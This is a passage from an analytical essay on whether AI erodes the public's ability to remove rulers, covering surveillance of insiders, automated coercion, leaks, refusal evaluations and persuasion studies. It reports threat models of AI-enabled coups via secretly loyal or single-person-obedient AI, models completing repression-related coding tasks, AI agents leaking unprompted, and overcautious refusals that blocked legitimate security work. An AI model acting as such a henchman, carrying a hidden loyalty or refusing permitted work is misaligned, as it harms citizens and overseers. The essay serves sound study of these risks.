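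This is a good objection to mass surveillance, but it is much weaker for surveillance of insiders, because there are so few of them. In an officer corps of 10,000 with ten plotters, the same system would flag nearly all ten plotters and about 100 loyal officers. A ruler could quickly retire all 110. He would lose some good officers and frighten the rest, as in past purges, but he would have to guess much less about whom to purge. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves say that AI works better when the state already has a suspect than when it has to pick unknown people out of millions. Officers are closer to known suspects, because the army already keeps their personnel files and issues their phones.

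Insiders can also resist surveillance. According to Gunitsky, a Chinese system called Zero Trust looked for offences such as embezzlement by comparing records from over 150 state databases. It had flagged 8,700 civil servants by the time local governments began to roll it back in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored. Generals could presumably resist such monitoring at least as well.

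AI surveillance should reduce secret coups more than open refusals to fire on a crowd, because a soldier who refuses openly isn't hiding anything. Cameras may help the regime find him afterwards, but only if the regime survives. Removal capacity concerns rulers whom most people want gone, so fewer coups by small cliques would not reduce it. Surveillance would reduce it where officers need to consult each other before they dare let a crowd overthrow the ruler. Nobody seems to know how often officers need to do this. The fall in coups after 2000 doesn't help answer the question, because it began well before rulers had these tools.

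### How much coercion machines do in 2026

Repression involves finding people, deciding what to do with them, using force, and then detaining them or holding the ground. Automation has gone furthest in finding people. Weber's *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* describes the world's largest AI-based public surveillance system, in which software has taken over more and more police work. Officers increasingly sit in command centres watching screens, which Weber compares to the work of drone pilots.

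People still make many of the decisions. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that software acting by itself across a whole country can produce thousands of false alarms even with a small error rate, but having humans check every alert creates a backlog and removes the speed that made AI attractive. Better software would ease this problem, and software has improved quickly, so the bottleneck may not last in its present form.

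Of the work that keeps a ruler in power, using force still depends the most on people. In January 2026, when Iran faced its largest protests since 1979, the government relied on live ammunition and foreign militias rather than on its AI cameras. Machines play a larger role in war, but according to Forethought, military AI was still designed to follow instructions as of April 2025, and human operators were responsible for staying within the law. Forethought also found that autonomous systems were not yet widespread enough for someone to stage a coup by hacking them.

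Drones reduce the number of people a ruler needs for killing and surveillance more than the number needed for mass arrests. A few operators can watch a city or kill people from the air, without riflemen who can see their victims' faces, but drones cannot handcuff 5,000 protesters, drive them to a stadium and guard them for a month. A ruler willing to kill from a distance may therefore need far fewer people than one who wants to make arrests, which is a worrying incentive to kill. Rulers have usually had reasons to prefer arrests, because massacres can enrage the public and split the army, but the risk of splitting the army matters less as the army's role shrinks.

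AI has gone further in replacing people whose jobs involve no force. Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that nobody will arrest them or search their homes. Such presenters also will not protest on air, as the Russian television employee Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she walked onto a live news programme with an anti-war sign.

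Gunitsky calls the engineers that an automated state would still need "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to choose emperors. They could delay an alert by a few hours or let a camera feed fail at a critical moment, and the ruler might not be able to tell. Russia seems to have recognised the risk of losing such people. When IT specialists began to leave in 2022, it offered their firms tax breaks and offered the specialists subsidised mortgages and exemption from conscription.

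States that rent their AI also depend on foreigners. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer until the controls ended on June 30. An autocrat whose security service relied on those models would have suddenly lost access to them.

These engineers are a check on a ruler, though perhaps not one the public can use. In Gunitsky's example, they strike a deal with a challenger. A crowd can appeal directly to frightened conscripts nearby, many of whom have relatives among the protesters, but not to forty well-paid specialists in a data centre or a company in another country.

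### How fewer cooperators change the odds

Suppose an order needs the obedience of at least *m* out of *n* people, and each refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that the order succeeds is

$$P(\text{success})=\sum_{k=m}^{n}\binom{n}{k}(1-r)^k\,r^{\,n-k}$$

where *k* is the number who obey. If the order needs 80 of 100 soldiers and each refuses with probability 0.25, about 75 will obey on average, and the order succeeds about 15% of the time. Now let ten operators do the same job with machines, and let eight of them be enough. If they are as likely to refuse as the soldiers were, the order succeeds about 53% of the time. If the ruler hand-picks ten people who each refuse with probability 0.01, it fails about once in 9,000 attempts.

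A small force helps a ruler mainly because its members can be hand-picked, and ten fanatics are far easier to find than a hundred. Shrinking the force without making its members more willing to obey can even make an order more likely to fail. If each person refused with probability 0.15, the order would succeed about 93% of the time with 100 soldiers but only 82% with ten operators, because three refusals are enough to stop a group of ten.

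Machines can also make a large difference without replacing many soldiers. If drones did the work of ten of the hundred soldiers, 70 would have to obey instead of 80, and the chance of success would rise from 15% to about 90%. The increase is so large because, without the drones, the order would usually fail by a narrow margin.

All of this assumes that refusals are independent, which they plainly are not. To see how much this matters, suppose the average refusal rate stays at 25% but soldiers' expectations of one another vary. On half the occasions they expect everyone to obey, and each refuses with probability 0.05. On the other half they expect the unit to disobey, and each refuses with probability 0.45. For the hand-picked operators, suppose the extreme case in which all ten refuse together one time in a hundred.

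| Who must obey | Success if refusals are independent | Success if refusals move together |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 soldiers | 15% | 50% |
| 70 of 100 soldiers, with drones doing the rest | 90% | 50% |
| 8 of 10 operators | 53% | 54% |
| 8 of 10 hand-picked operators | 99.99% | 99% |

When refusals are correlated, whether a unit carries out its orders depends almost entirely on its shared mood. Drones that replace ten soldiers no longer help, because a unit that breaks loses about 45 soldiers to refusals. Ten ordinary operators are barely more reliable than a hundred soldiers. The hand-picked operators become about ninety times as likely to fail, but still fail only 1% of the time.

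Armies seem closer to the last column, where soldiers tend to refuse or obey together. In four of Barany's six Arab countries, the regular military acted more or less as one. If that pattern is typical, modest automation may do less damage than the calculation assuming independent refusals suggests, and the danger begins when a ruler no longer needs anyone who might refuse. However, the probabilities in the example are invented, and applying it to a real country would require knowing how refusal spreads through particular units, which armies do not publish.

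### AI-enabled coups and the last mile

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends this reasoning to the point where the ruler needs almost nobody. A coup today requires soldiers to cooperate, and mature democracies rarely have one because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. Forethought identifies three ways in which advanced AI could remove this protection:

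- Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that obey one person. An army in a hurry, for example, might buy robots that follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first.
- Someone with control over AI development could give systems a hidden loyalty that survives the army's testing.
- A few officials or executives could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to outplan or outfight everyone else.

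Insiders could also gain power in this way. For example, a sitting president could shut out the legislature and the courts. The new rulers could then replace strikers with AI, and eventually their own supporters too, leaving nobody in a position to defect.

An automated guard in the capital might be enough to seize power, even without a fully automated army, because small forces have done so before when the others stood aside. The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber offence, and most of its military routes also assume that armed forces have widely deployed fully autonomous weapons. The report described this as far beyond the AI of April 2025. AI has advanced a great deal since then, mostly in work done on computers, so it is probably closer to the assumed level in planning and hacking than in robot infantry.

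Whether AI systems that do the work of soldiers, police or officials would obey an illegal order depends on how their makers train them. *Law-Following AI* warns that government AI agents might follow unlawful orders more readily than human staff do, unless designers prevent it. Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. An assessor could check whether an army does both.

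Jie (Jason) Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026) gives the opposing view. Its central claim is that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but they still rely on coercion, and the henchmen who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian expects the burden on autocrats to grow in unexpected ways.

The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different levels of automation.

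| What machines do | Whom the ruler still needs | Last-mile argument | AI-enabled coup argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and track people | Officers to arrest, guard and shoot | Holds | Holds only for coups that still use human soldiers, with much stronger AI advising the plotters |
| Also carry weapons, under human control | Fewer officers, plus operators and engineers | Holds, but fewer people can refuse | As above |
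| Use force without human approval | Mainly engineers | Fails for soldiers; engineers can still refuse | Holds, if these machines are widespread or guard the capital |
| Also maintain and retrain themselves | Possibly nobody | Fails | Holds in full |

China's police and Iran's crackdown both belong near the top of this table, so Lian's argument describes 2026 better than Forethought's does. It offers little reassurance about later years, because it depends on rulers needing henchmen, and rulers are trying to reduce that need. Forethought's argument is a forecast, and the slowest part to arrive will probably be machines that can hold a street, a prison or a ministry for weeks. National averages could hide the change when it comes. An army of 200,000 might look almost entirely human while one automated brigade guarded the president, and that brigade might be the only unit whose refusal had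 ever mattered.

An assessor could conclude that defection no longer threatens a particular ruler only after seeing the regime clear the centre of its capital and hold it against a large hostile crowd. The regime would have to do this with so few people, including engineers, that the ruler could have hand-picked them all.

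## Whether officials can still leak, delay and refuse

A president can order tax audits of every opposition donor, but an official in the tax office has to carry them out. That official could refuse outright, but this usually ends a career. Safer options are to plead a heavy workload, ask for the order in writing, or leak a copy to a journalist.

Leaks, delays and refusals seldom remove a ruler directly. A leak can expose a crime to the public and give courts and voters evidence. It also shows other insiders that someone near the top has turned against the ruler. Officials, like soldiers, are often willing to act only once they know that others will. Delay helps mostly by giving others time to step in. If an unlawful order takes six months to carry out instead of a week, a court or an election may stop it first.

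### Two presidents who fell after leaks

On September 14, 2000, a Peruvian cable channel showed a video of Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service, handing a congressman $15,000 to join President Alberto Fujimori's side. Fujimori's party had won only 52 of the 120 seats in Congress that April, and the video showed how Fujimori had been building a majority. Montesinos had made the recording, and someone with access to his tapes passed it to opposition politicians. Two days after the broadcast, Fujimori announced a new election and said he would not run in it.

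Fujimori was still president, however. Over the next two months Montesinos fled, congressmen abandoned the government, and the opposition won control of Congress. Fujimori flew to Asia and faxed his resignation from Tokyo. Congress rejected it and removed him as morally unfit.

The leak needed a broadcaster willing to show it and a Congress able to act on it. Montesinos had bribed the owners of most major television channels, but not the small cable channel that aired the leak. The economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido, who studied his records, found in 2004 that a typical bribe to a channel owner was about a hundred times as large as one to a politician.

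Mark Felt, the second-ranking official at the FBI, secretly guided reporters investigating the 1972 break-in at the Democratic Party's Watergate offices. President Richard Nixon's staff identified him as a source within months. In a White House recording from that October, the chief of staff warned that Felt would "unload everything" if they moved against him. Felt stayed in his job until 1973.

Nixon resigned in August 1974, and Felt's leaks were only one of the causes. They helped keep the story in the news until a judge, a Senate committee and special prosecutors could compel testimony. An aide then revealed under questioning that Nixon taped his conversations, the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes, and senior Republicans told him he no longer had enough support in the Senate to survive an impeachment trial.

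Nixon's officials also refused orders. In 1972 a White House aide gave the head of the tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred people connected with Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, locked the list in a safe and did nothing. He later gave it to a congressional committee.

These cases are well known because the leaks worked, and there seems to be no count of leaks that changed nothing. Even so, both leaks depended on institutions that the president did not fully control. An assessor who finds that officials can still leak should therefore check whether anyone can still publish the leak and act on it.

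### Monitoring the people who run the state

Officials can resist partly because politicians cannot see exactly what they think or do. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that AI is making officials easier to monitor. States are collecting more data on their own staff, and AI tools can merge and analyse records once kept in separate systems. Illiberal leaders can then identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa draws on cases from democracies and autocracies, and wants democracies to update the laws that protect officials' autonomy.

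Existing protections typically limit the grounds on which a minister can dismiss an official. That may not be enough once a minister has a ranked list of officials whose loyalty is in doubt, because the minister can lawfully sideline them in many other ways, such as transferring them to a remote office. New laws would probably have to restrict which records a government may combine and what it may do with the result.

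Rulers and their deputies wanted lists of loyal and disloyal officials long before computers. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) retells the story of Zhao Gao, a chancellor in ancient China who was planning a revolt and wanted to know which officials would obey him. He brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and he later prosecuted those who had called it a deer. Software that reads officials' messages could produce a similar list without a staged test. The story should also worry rulers, because whoever operates a monitoring system learns who is loyal before the ruler does, and Zhao Gao used his test against the emperor.

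Monitoring also makes delay harder. A clerk who stalls political cases needs an excuse that the minister cannot check. Software that compares how long each clerk takes on each type of file could show that one spends three days on ordinary audits and three weeks on audits of opposition donors. Monitored officials may resist, as Chinese officials did against the Zero Trust system.

### A leaker's odds

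Governments can trace leaks without advanced AI. In 2017 a contractor for the US National Security Agency, Reality Winner, printed a secret report and mailed it to a news site. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner among them had emailed the site from a work computer. A court sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

Access logs become much more revealing when someone leaks repeatedly. Suppose that an agency has 10,000 staff and that 200 of them open any given document. One leaked document leaves 200 suspects. If the readers of different documents were unrelated, the expected number of innocent people who had opened all three of three leaked documents would be

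$$10{,}000 \times 0.02^3 = 0.08$$

and there would be about a 92% chance that the leaker was the only suspect. In practice colleagues read the same files, so the logs might point to a team of twenty instead. Investigators can question twenty people in a week.

Document marking can identify a leaker from a single document. The agency gives each reader a slightly different version, and the leaked text shows whose copy it was. Choosing between two synonyms in each of ten places gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, which a language model can write in minutes. Leakers can protect themselves by describing the document in their own words, but then the journalist has no document to show a court. Two leakers could also compare their copies to look for the marks, but finding each other would be risky.

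Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour, such as an official opening files outside their own field at midnight. Like mass surveillance, it produces many false alarms when real threats are rare. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce false alarms but miss more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe China as lurching between tightening and loosening. False alarms are a serious problem for a government trying to predict who will leak, but much less so after a leak, when access logs have narrowed the search. For example, a system that flags 99% of leakers and 1% of everyone else might scan all 10,000 staff for one leaker. A flagged person would then have about a 1% chance of being the leaker. If the system scanned only the 200 who opened the leaked document, the chance would be about 33%.

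Monitoring should therefore work mainly by deterrence, because officials know that an investigation would probably identify them if they leaked. A single leak can still be enough, whereas a mutiny needs many soldiers. If *n* officials know about a crime and each independently leaks it with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| | 200 officials know | 10 officials know |
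|---|---|---|
| Each has a 1% chance of leaking | 87% | 10% |
| Each has a 0.1% chance of leaking | 18% | 1% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show that a ruler can suppress leaks either by frightening officials or by relying on fewer of them. Automation reduces the number of people who see the files even if nobody introduced it to stop leaks.

A government that identifies a leaker may still be unable to punish them. Nixon's staff knew Felt was leaking but left him in place because he knew too much. An official with damaging knowledge and somewhere to publish it keeps some protection even under perfect monitoring.

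### What AI does for the people who receive leaks

More than 370 journalists worked for about a year on the Panama Papers, 11.5 million files from a law firm that set up offshore companies, before publication in 2016. Iceland's prime minister stepped down within days, after the files revealed his past stake in an offshore company and a large crowd protested outside parliament. AI could now do the first reading of such an archive far faster, list the people named in it and check them against company registers. A small newspaper in exile would gain the most, because it could never assign hundreds of reporters to a story.

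But reading leaked files faster helps only if someone leaks them. If monitoring cuts the chance of a leak from 87% to 18%, as in the table, each leak would have to become almost five times as likely to have an effect to make up for the loss. That is impossible if more than about a fifth of leaks already had an effect.

AI also makes genuine evidence easier to deny. A president in Fujimori's position could now dismiss the video as a fake. Journalists can respond by showing where a recording came from, but the details that prove it is genuine, such as the original file and the time of copying, may also expose the person who supplied it. Even an unsigned memo could expose its author. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal post by an OpenAI researcher, cites work showing that language models can identify anonymous people from ordinary text at scale.

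### When software replaces the official

According to the same post, if AI agents replaced the staff of the American tax service, its leaders could investigate their political enemies on a large scale, using a workforce that would not leak or disobey. This would require no robots or genius-level AI, and the author thinks current models can already do much of the work, or nearly so. Even well-behaved agents might not prevent this. Johnnie Walters could recognize the political targeting because he had the whole list, but an agent might see only an order to audit one taxpayer, with no sign that the target was chosen for political reasons.

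Designers could partly fix this by having a separate system check all the audits together. This might reveal, for example, that nine in ten targets had donated to the same party. But someone outside the ruler's control would have to receive the warning.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) also describe automating officials' discretion as one way that very advanced AI could push a free society towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state that controls its people too tightly. They see an opposite danger too, that the state loses legitimacy to private groups that use AI better. Refusing to automate is therefore also risky if it leaves a government too weak to do what voters elected it to do.

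A more automated administration may also hide its failures better. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures in more capable and more digitised states, after accounting for growth in AI use. Niu attributes this to such administrations absorbing errors internally. But better-run governments may instead make fewer errors, and counts of public incidents cannot easily distinguish between these explanations.

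*Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require them to be designed to refuse illegal acts even when the user orders them. The paper warns against "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and treat the law only as a source of possible trouble. A henchman would often behave well, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped, but it would break the law whenever doing so served its user.

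The threat of lawsuits does little to restrain such agents in government, because immunity rules often shield the state and its staff. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore favour requiring an agency to show that its agents follow the law before it uses them in high-stakes work. They give priority to core criminal and constitutional law and do not ask for perfect obedience to every rule, so an agent could sometimes take an action that might turn out to be illegal.

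Law-following agents would preserve some of what human officials do, but they would help less where the ruler writes the laws. A president who controls parliament can legalise surveillance before ordering it, and a law-following agent would then carry it out. Such an agent would also probably not leak state secrets, since leaking them is usually a crime. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models already lists "unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing" among the misaligned behaviours the company tests for. There are good reasons to discourage such leaks, since a model often sees only part of a situation and anyone can feed it forged evidence. But replacing officials with well-behaved AI could end most leaks, even if it kept some refusals.

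### Whether models refuse

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading AI models in March 2026 on 138 requests based on the methods of past authoritarians, such as building a system to find protest organisers. The requests had six levels of difficulty, from blunt demands to coding tasks inside software clearly built for repression. Other AI models graded the answers, and Hall counted a model as resisting if it scored at least four out of five.

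Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 half, and DeepSeek V3.2 about a fifth. On the coding jobs, all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social-credit database without questioning the database's purpose. The coding result is more worrying, because an unlawful government project would mostly reach an AI agent as a series of routine tasks.

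Newer models do better on a revised test with 103 scenarios that Hall has withheld from developers. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reproduces the scores from July 20, 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 resisted 91% of the requests, China's Kimi K3 90%, GPT-5.6 Sol 85%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12%. Claude Fable 5 also resisted 22 of 24 scenarios in which the harm emerged over several coding requests. The older Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 71% of these scenarios, though it had complied with nearly all the coding jobs in March, so some of the apparent progress on coding must come from the change of test.

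Anthropic now scores its models on "undermining liberal democracy", a measure inspired by Hall's test that covers planning coups, tampering with elections and politically motivated surveillance. According to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, the company also uses the test in training, and Hall wants new scenarios kept secret so that models cannot learn the answers. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authority it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. An AI agent told that a judge has approved a wiretap may have only the word of the person giving the order, while a human clerk who doubted it could telephone the court.

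Refusals can also protect rulers. *An Export We Don't Want*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of governments that punish such criticism, compared with 14% for governments that permit it. A high refusal rate is therefore a good sign only if the model is refusing people who would help a bad ruler, rather than the ruler's critics.

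### Company limits on surveillance

AI companies can also restrict what governments do with their models. Anthropic let the US military use Claude but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and killing without human control. The Pentagon demanded to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose and, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, labeled the company a security risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

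On August 27, 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not turn the contract dispute into a wider campaign, for instance by forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. In September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

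OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon rules out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially bought data about Americans, Windows on Theory reports. Governments sometimes buy data to get around limits on collecting it, and a promise to permit "every lawful use" would prevent them from analyzing that data only where the law does. The agreement does not cover the FBI or the immigration authorities. According to Windows on Theory, the real test will be the safeguards OpenAI builds rather than the wording of the contract.

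### Who can override a refusal

| What stands in the way | Who could override it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A human official | A superior | Dismiss or bypass the official, who still knows about the order |
| A model's training | The developer, or anyone who holds the model's weights | Retrain it |
| A model's training | The user | Disguise the purpose or switch to another model |
| A company's contract | The company's leaders or the government | Renegotiate, change supplier or punish the company |
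| A legal duty on AI agents | The legislature, or a ruler whom courts cannot restrain | Change the law or ignore it |

An official who is overridden can still act as a witness, as Nixon's aides found when Walters handed the list to Congress, but overriding a model may leave only a log that the ruler controls. Hall accepts that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails, and wants rules that restrain those people directly. A ruler can also switch to a more obedient system, so the refusal rate of the most obedient model that can do the job matters more than the average across the market. In July, DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted only 12% of Hall's requests.

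An AI that refuses lawful orders can also be dangerous. Hall notes that the same request may be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression, depending on facts the model does not have. Guardrails already block some legitimate work. According to Live in the Future, when the AI company Hugging Face tried to investigate an attack on its systems in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's code, so the company had to use a Chinese model on its own computers.

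The danger grows with the share of government work that one model does. Copies of the same model may all refuse a doubtful order that some human officials would carry out, and the developer can change every copy with a single update. A newly elected government might then be unable to dismiss its predecessor's loyalists or investigate the old president, because the model had wrongly classed this as persecution. That would reduce removal capacity, since voters would have changed the ruler without gaining control of the state.

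A model's refusals are probably safest when they are open, limited to a short, published list of plainly illegal acts, and subject to court review. Governments should also keep enough trained staff to do essential work without the model. These staff would limit the damage from a mistaken refusal, and they could still leak.

The evidence that a country had lost this channel would be a series of plainly unlawful orders that its offices carried out without leaks or delays, and with no refusals except those the ruler could quickly override. The orders would have to be known from sources outside the government.

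## Whether elections, strikes and taxes still constrain rulers

Most people never get the chance to refuse a ruler's order, but they can withhold their votes, work and taxes. Losing an election gives a ruler a reason to leave. Strikes and unpaid taxes make it harder to pay the people who would help the ruler stay.

### Why a ruler who loses leaves

A president who loses an election still commands the army the next morning. Suppose that holding on to power is worth *V* to him, leaving peacefully is worth *L*, and trying to stay but failing is worth *F*. If the attempt would fail with probability *q*, he does better to leave when

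$$L > (1-q)V + qF, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{V-L}{V-F}$$

Suppose that keeping power is worth 100 to a ruler and that a failed attempt to keep it, which ends in prison, is worth 0. If he expects a safe retirement worth 60, he should leave once the chance of failure passes 40%. If he expects the winners to prosecute him even if he leaves, so that leaving is worth only 10, he should leave only once the chance of failure passes 90%.

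An election defeat raises the chance of failure because it shows everyone at once how many people oppose the ruler. Sudrians who praise their president in public can vote against him in secret, and each of them can then see from the total that their neighbours were pretending too. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2011) adds that an electoral calendar helps even when the ruler cheats, because cancelling or blatantly rigging a scheduled vote gives people a common signal to rebel. In a model from *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013), citizens can enforce even a close result if they learn enough from the vote about one another's preferences.

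An election that shows a ruler has lost support does not always remove him. In Venezuela in 2024, opposition volunteers collected tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, and these showed that Nicolás Maduro had lost by a wide margin. The armed forces stood by him and he stayed in power. Automated forces would likewise make a defeated ruler's attempt to stay in power less likely to fail, so a ruler who had them might ignore a landslide defeat.

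Leaving office is worth more to rulers who trust that they will be safe afterwards. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, recalls telling a Polish communist reformer that the party would lose a competitive election. The reformer answered that what mattered was what the party would lose. In Przeworski's data on about 3,000 elections since 1788, a country needed nine elections on average before power first changed hands between parties, 3.4 more for the second change and another 2.3 for the third. He thinks rulers learn from each handover that losing is survivable. Some of the pattern may instead reflect differences between countries, because those where losing was always fairly safe would reach their second handover sooner.

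### How often incumbents lose

Hern and Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* covers 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader or party that was eroding democracy sought another term. These incumbents lost 22 of 54 elections in democracies (41%) and 8 of 51 in autocracies (16%). Some defeated incumbents may not have left office, so these rates are an upper limit on how often the elections removed them.

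Even in fair systems, a ruler who loses a vote doesn't always lose office. Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025), in *Electoral Turnovers*, used 2,488 national elections to compare incumbents who barely lost with those who barely won. In parliamentary elections that choose the executive, narrowly losing first place raised the chance of a change of executive by 38 percentage points. A change was far from automatic, partly because a party that comes second can form a new coalition. They also found that electoral defeats improved economic performance over the following years, which suggests that turnover by election doesn't typically cause the harm that constant turnover does.

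Leaders who erode democracy leave more often than these defeat rates might suggest. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) counts 27 episodes of democratic erosion since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left without completing a turn to authoritarianism. Six of those 20 leaders, including Hungary's Viktor Orbán, lost re-election, and another six left because of term limits. A leader who leaves because of a term limit can hand power to a chosen successor, so an assessor shouldn't count every such exit as a removal by the public.

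Elections can endanger established dictatorships even when the official result is decided in advance. *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't* (Wig, Nygård and Knutsen, 2017) covers 259 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2008. Only 22% of the regimes' years were election years, but half of the collapses happened in them, so regimes collapsed about three and a half times as often in election years as in other years. Coups and protests around the vote account for some of these collapses. Weaker evidence suggests that elections strengthen dictatorships in the long run, for example by letting them buy off opponents. The absence of elections is therefore a bad sign for a society's capacity to remove its rulers, but their presence is only a weakly good sign.

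### Candidates and counts

Incumbents can interfere with an election before anyone votes. *Incumbency Advantage in Non-Democracies* (Egorov and Sonin, 2014) notes that incumbents can keep credible challengers off the ballot as well as organise fraud. Disqualification usually requires a legal pretext, and AI is well suited to finding one. In March 2025 Istanbul University annulled the degree of the city's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, over a transfer between universities in 1990. Turkish presidents must have a degree, and İmamoğlu was President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's leading rival. Finding that transfer did not require AI, but software that could read every tax return, property deed and nomination form might find some flaw in almost any rival's past.

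Quiet methods like this may also provoke less anger. Hern and Jacob find that incumbents in democracies were more likely to lose after highly visible repression, such as jailing opposition leaders or closing media outlets. Voters find legal and technical manoeuvres harder to recognise as attacks on democracy.

Counting ballots by hand at thousands of polling stations requires thousands of poll workers, any of whom could expose a false result. With central counting software, a ruler needs the cooperation of only a handful of people to falsify the count. That risk predates AI, but AI could help to invent results that pass the statistical tests analysts use to detect fraud. The opposition can also use AI to read photographs of 30,000 tally sheets in an hour or so and compare the sum with the official total. A ruler might respond by forging tally sheets. Signed paper copies held by rival parties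 are a good defence, and an assessor can check before election day whether the law provides for them.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Disqualification and fraud reduce removal capacity by stopping a majority from removing a ruler. Persuasion mostly affects whether a majority wants the ruler gone, but it can still protect a bad ruler in a close election.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours, moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control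 group. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as canvassers did.

AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

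Opinions about candidates appear harder to move than opinions about policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment in which a chat of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

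All of these experiments paid or recruited people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 Americans used it for everyday tasks for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

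The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the conversation shifted them by 21 points. Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Four in ten of the covert group never encountered the argument, but among those who did because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

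For an incumbent with much better AI than the opposition, the number of voters the AI talks to matters more than how well it argues. An incumbent losing 55% to 45% needs more than 5% of all voters to switch. If a conversation converts 4% of the people who have it, the incumbent loses even after talking to everyone. If it converts 21%, as conversations about universal basic income did, talking to a quarter of voters is enough. The 4% rate seems the better guide, because views of a long-serving president are probably much firmer than views of a policy few people have thought about.

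A ruler may be able to make people talk to a chatbot when a company could not, because people can switch from a commercial chatbot they dislike but may have no alternative to the state's for pensions or tax forms. An incumbent who also controls which models the country can use could leave rivals with weaker ones, or with models that decline to argue their case. Control over the election date would also help the incumbent, because the effects of persuasion fade over months. None of the experiments took place in a country where the government controls the media, so they can't show how much persuasion adds where people already hear only one side.

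### What strikes and unpaid taxes have done

A general strike closed banks, shops and railways in El Salvador in May 1944, and the dictator, Maximiliano Hernández Martínez, resigned within days. Strikes by oil workers halted Iran's oil exports in December 1978, three weeks before the Shah left. When Slobodan Milošević refused to accept his election defeat in Serbia in 2000, miners walked out at Kolubara, whose coal supplied about half of the country's electricity. Milošević conceded after a crowd stormed parliament.

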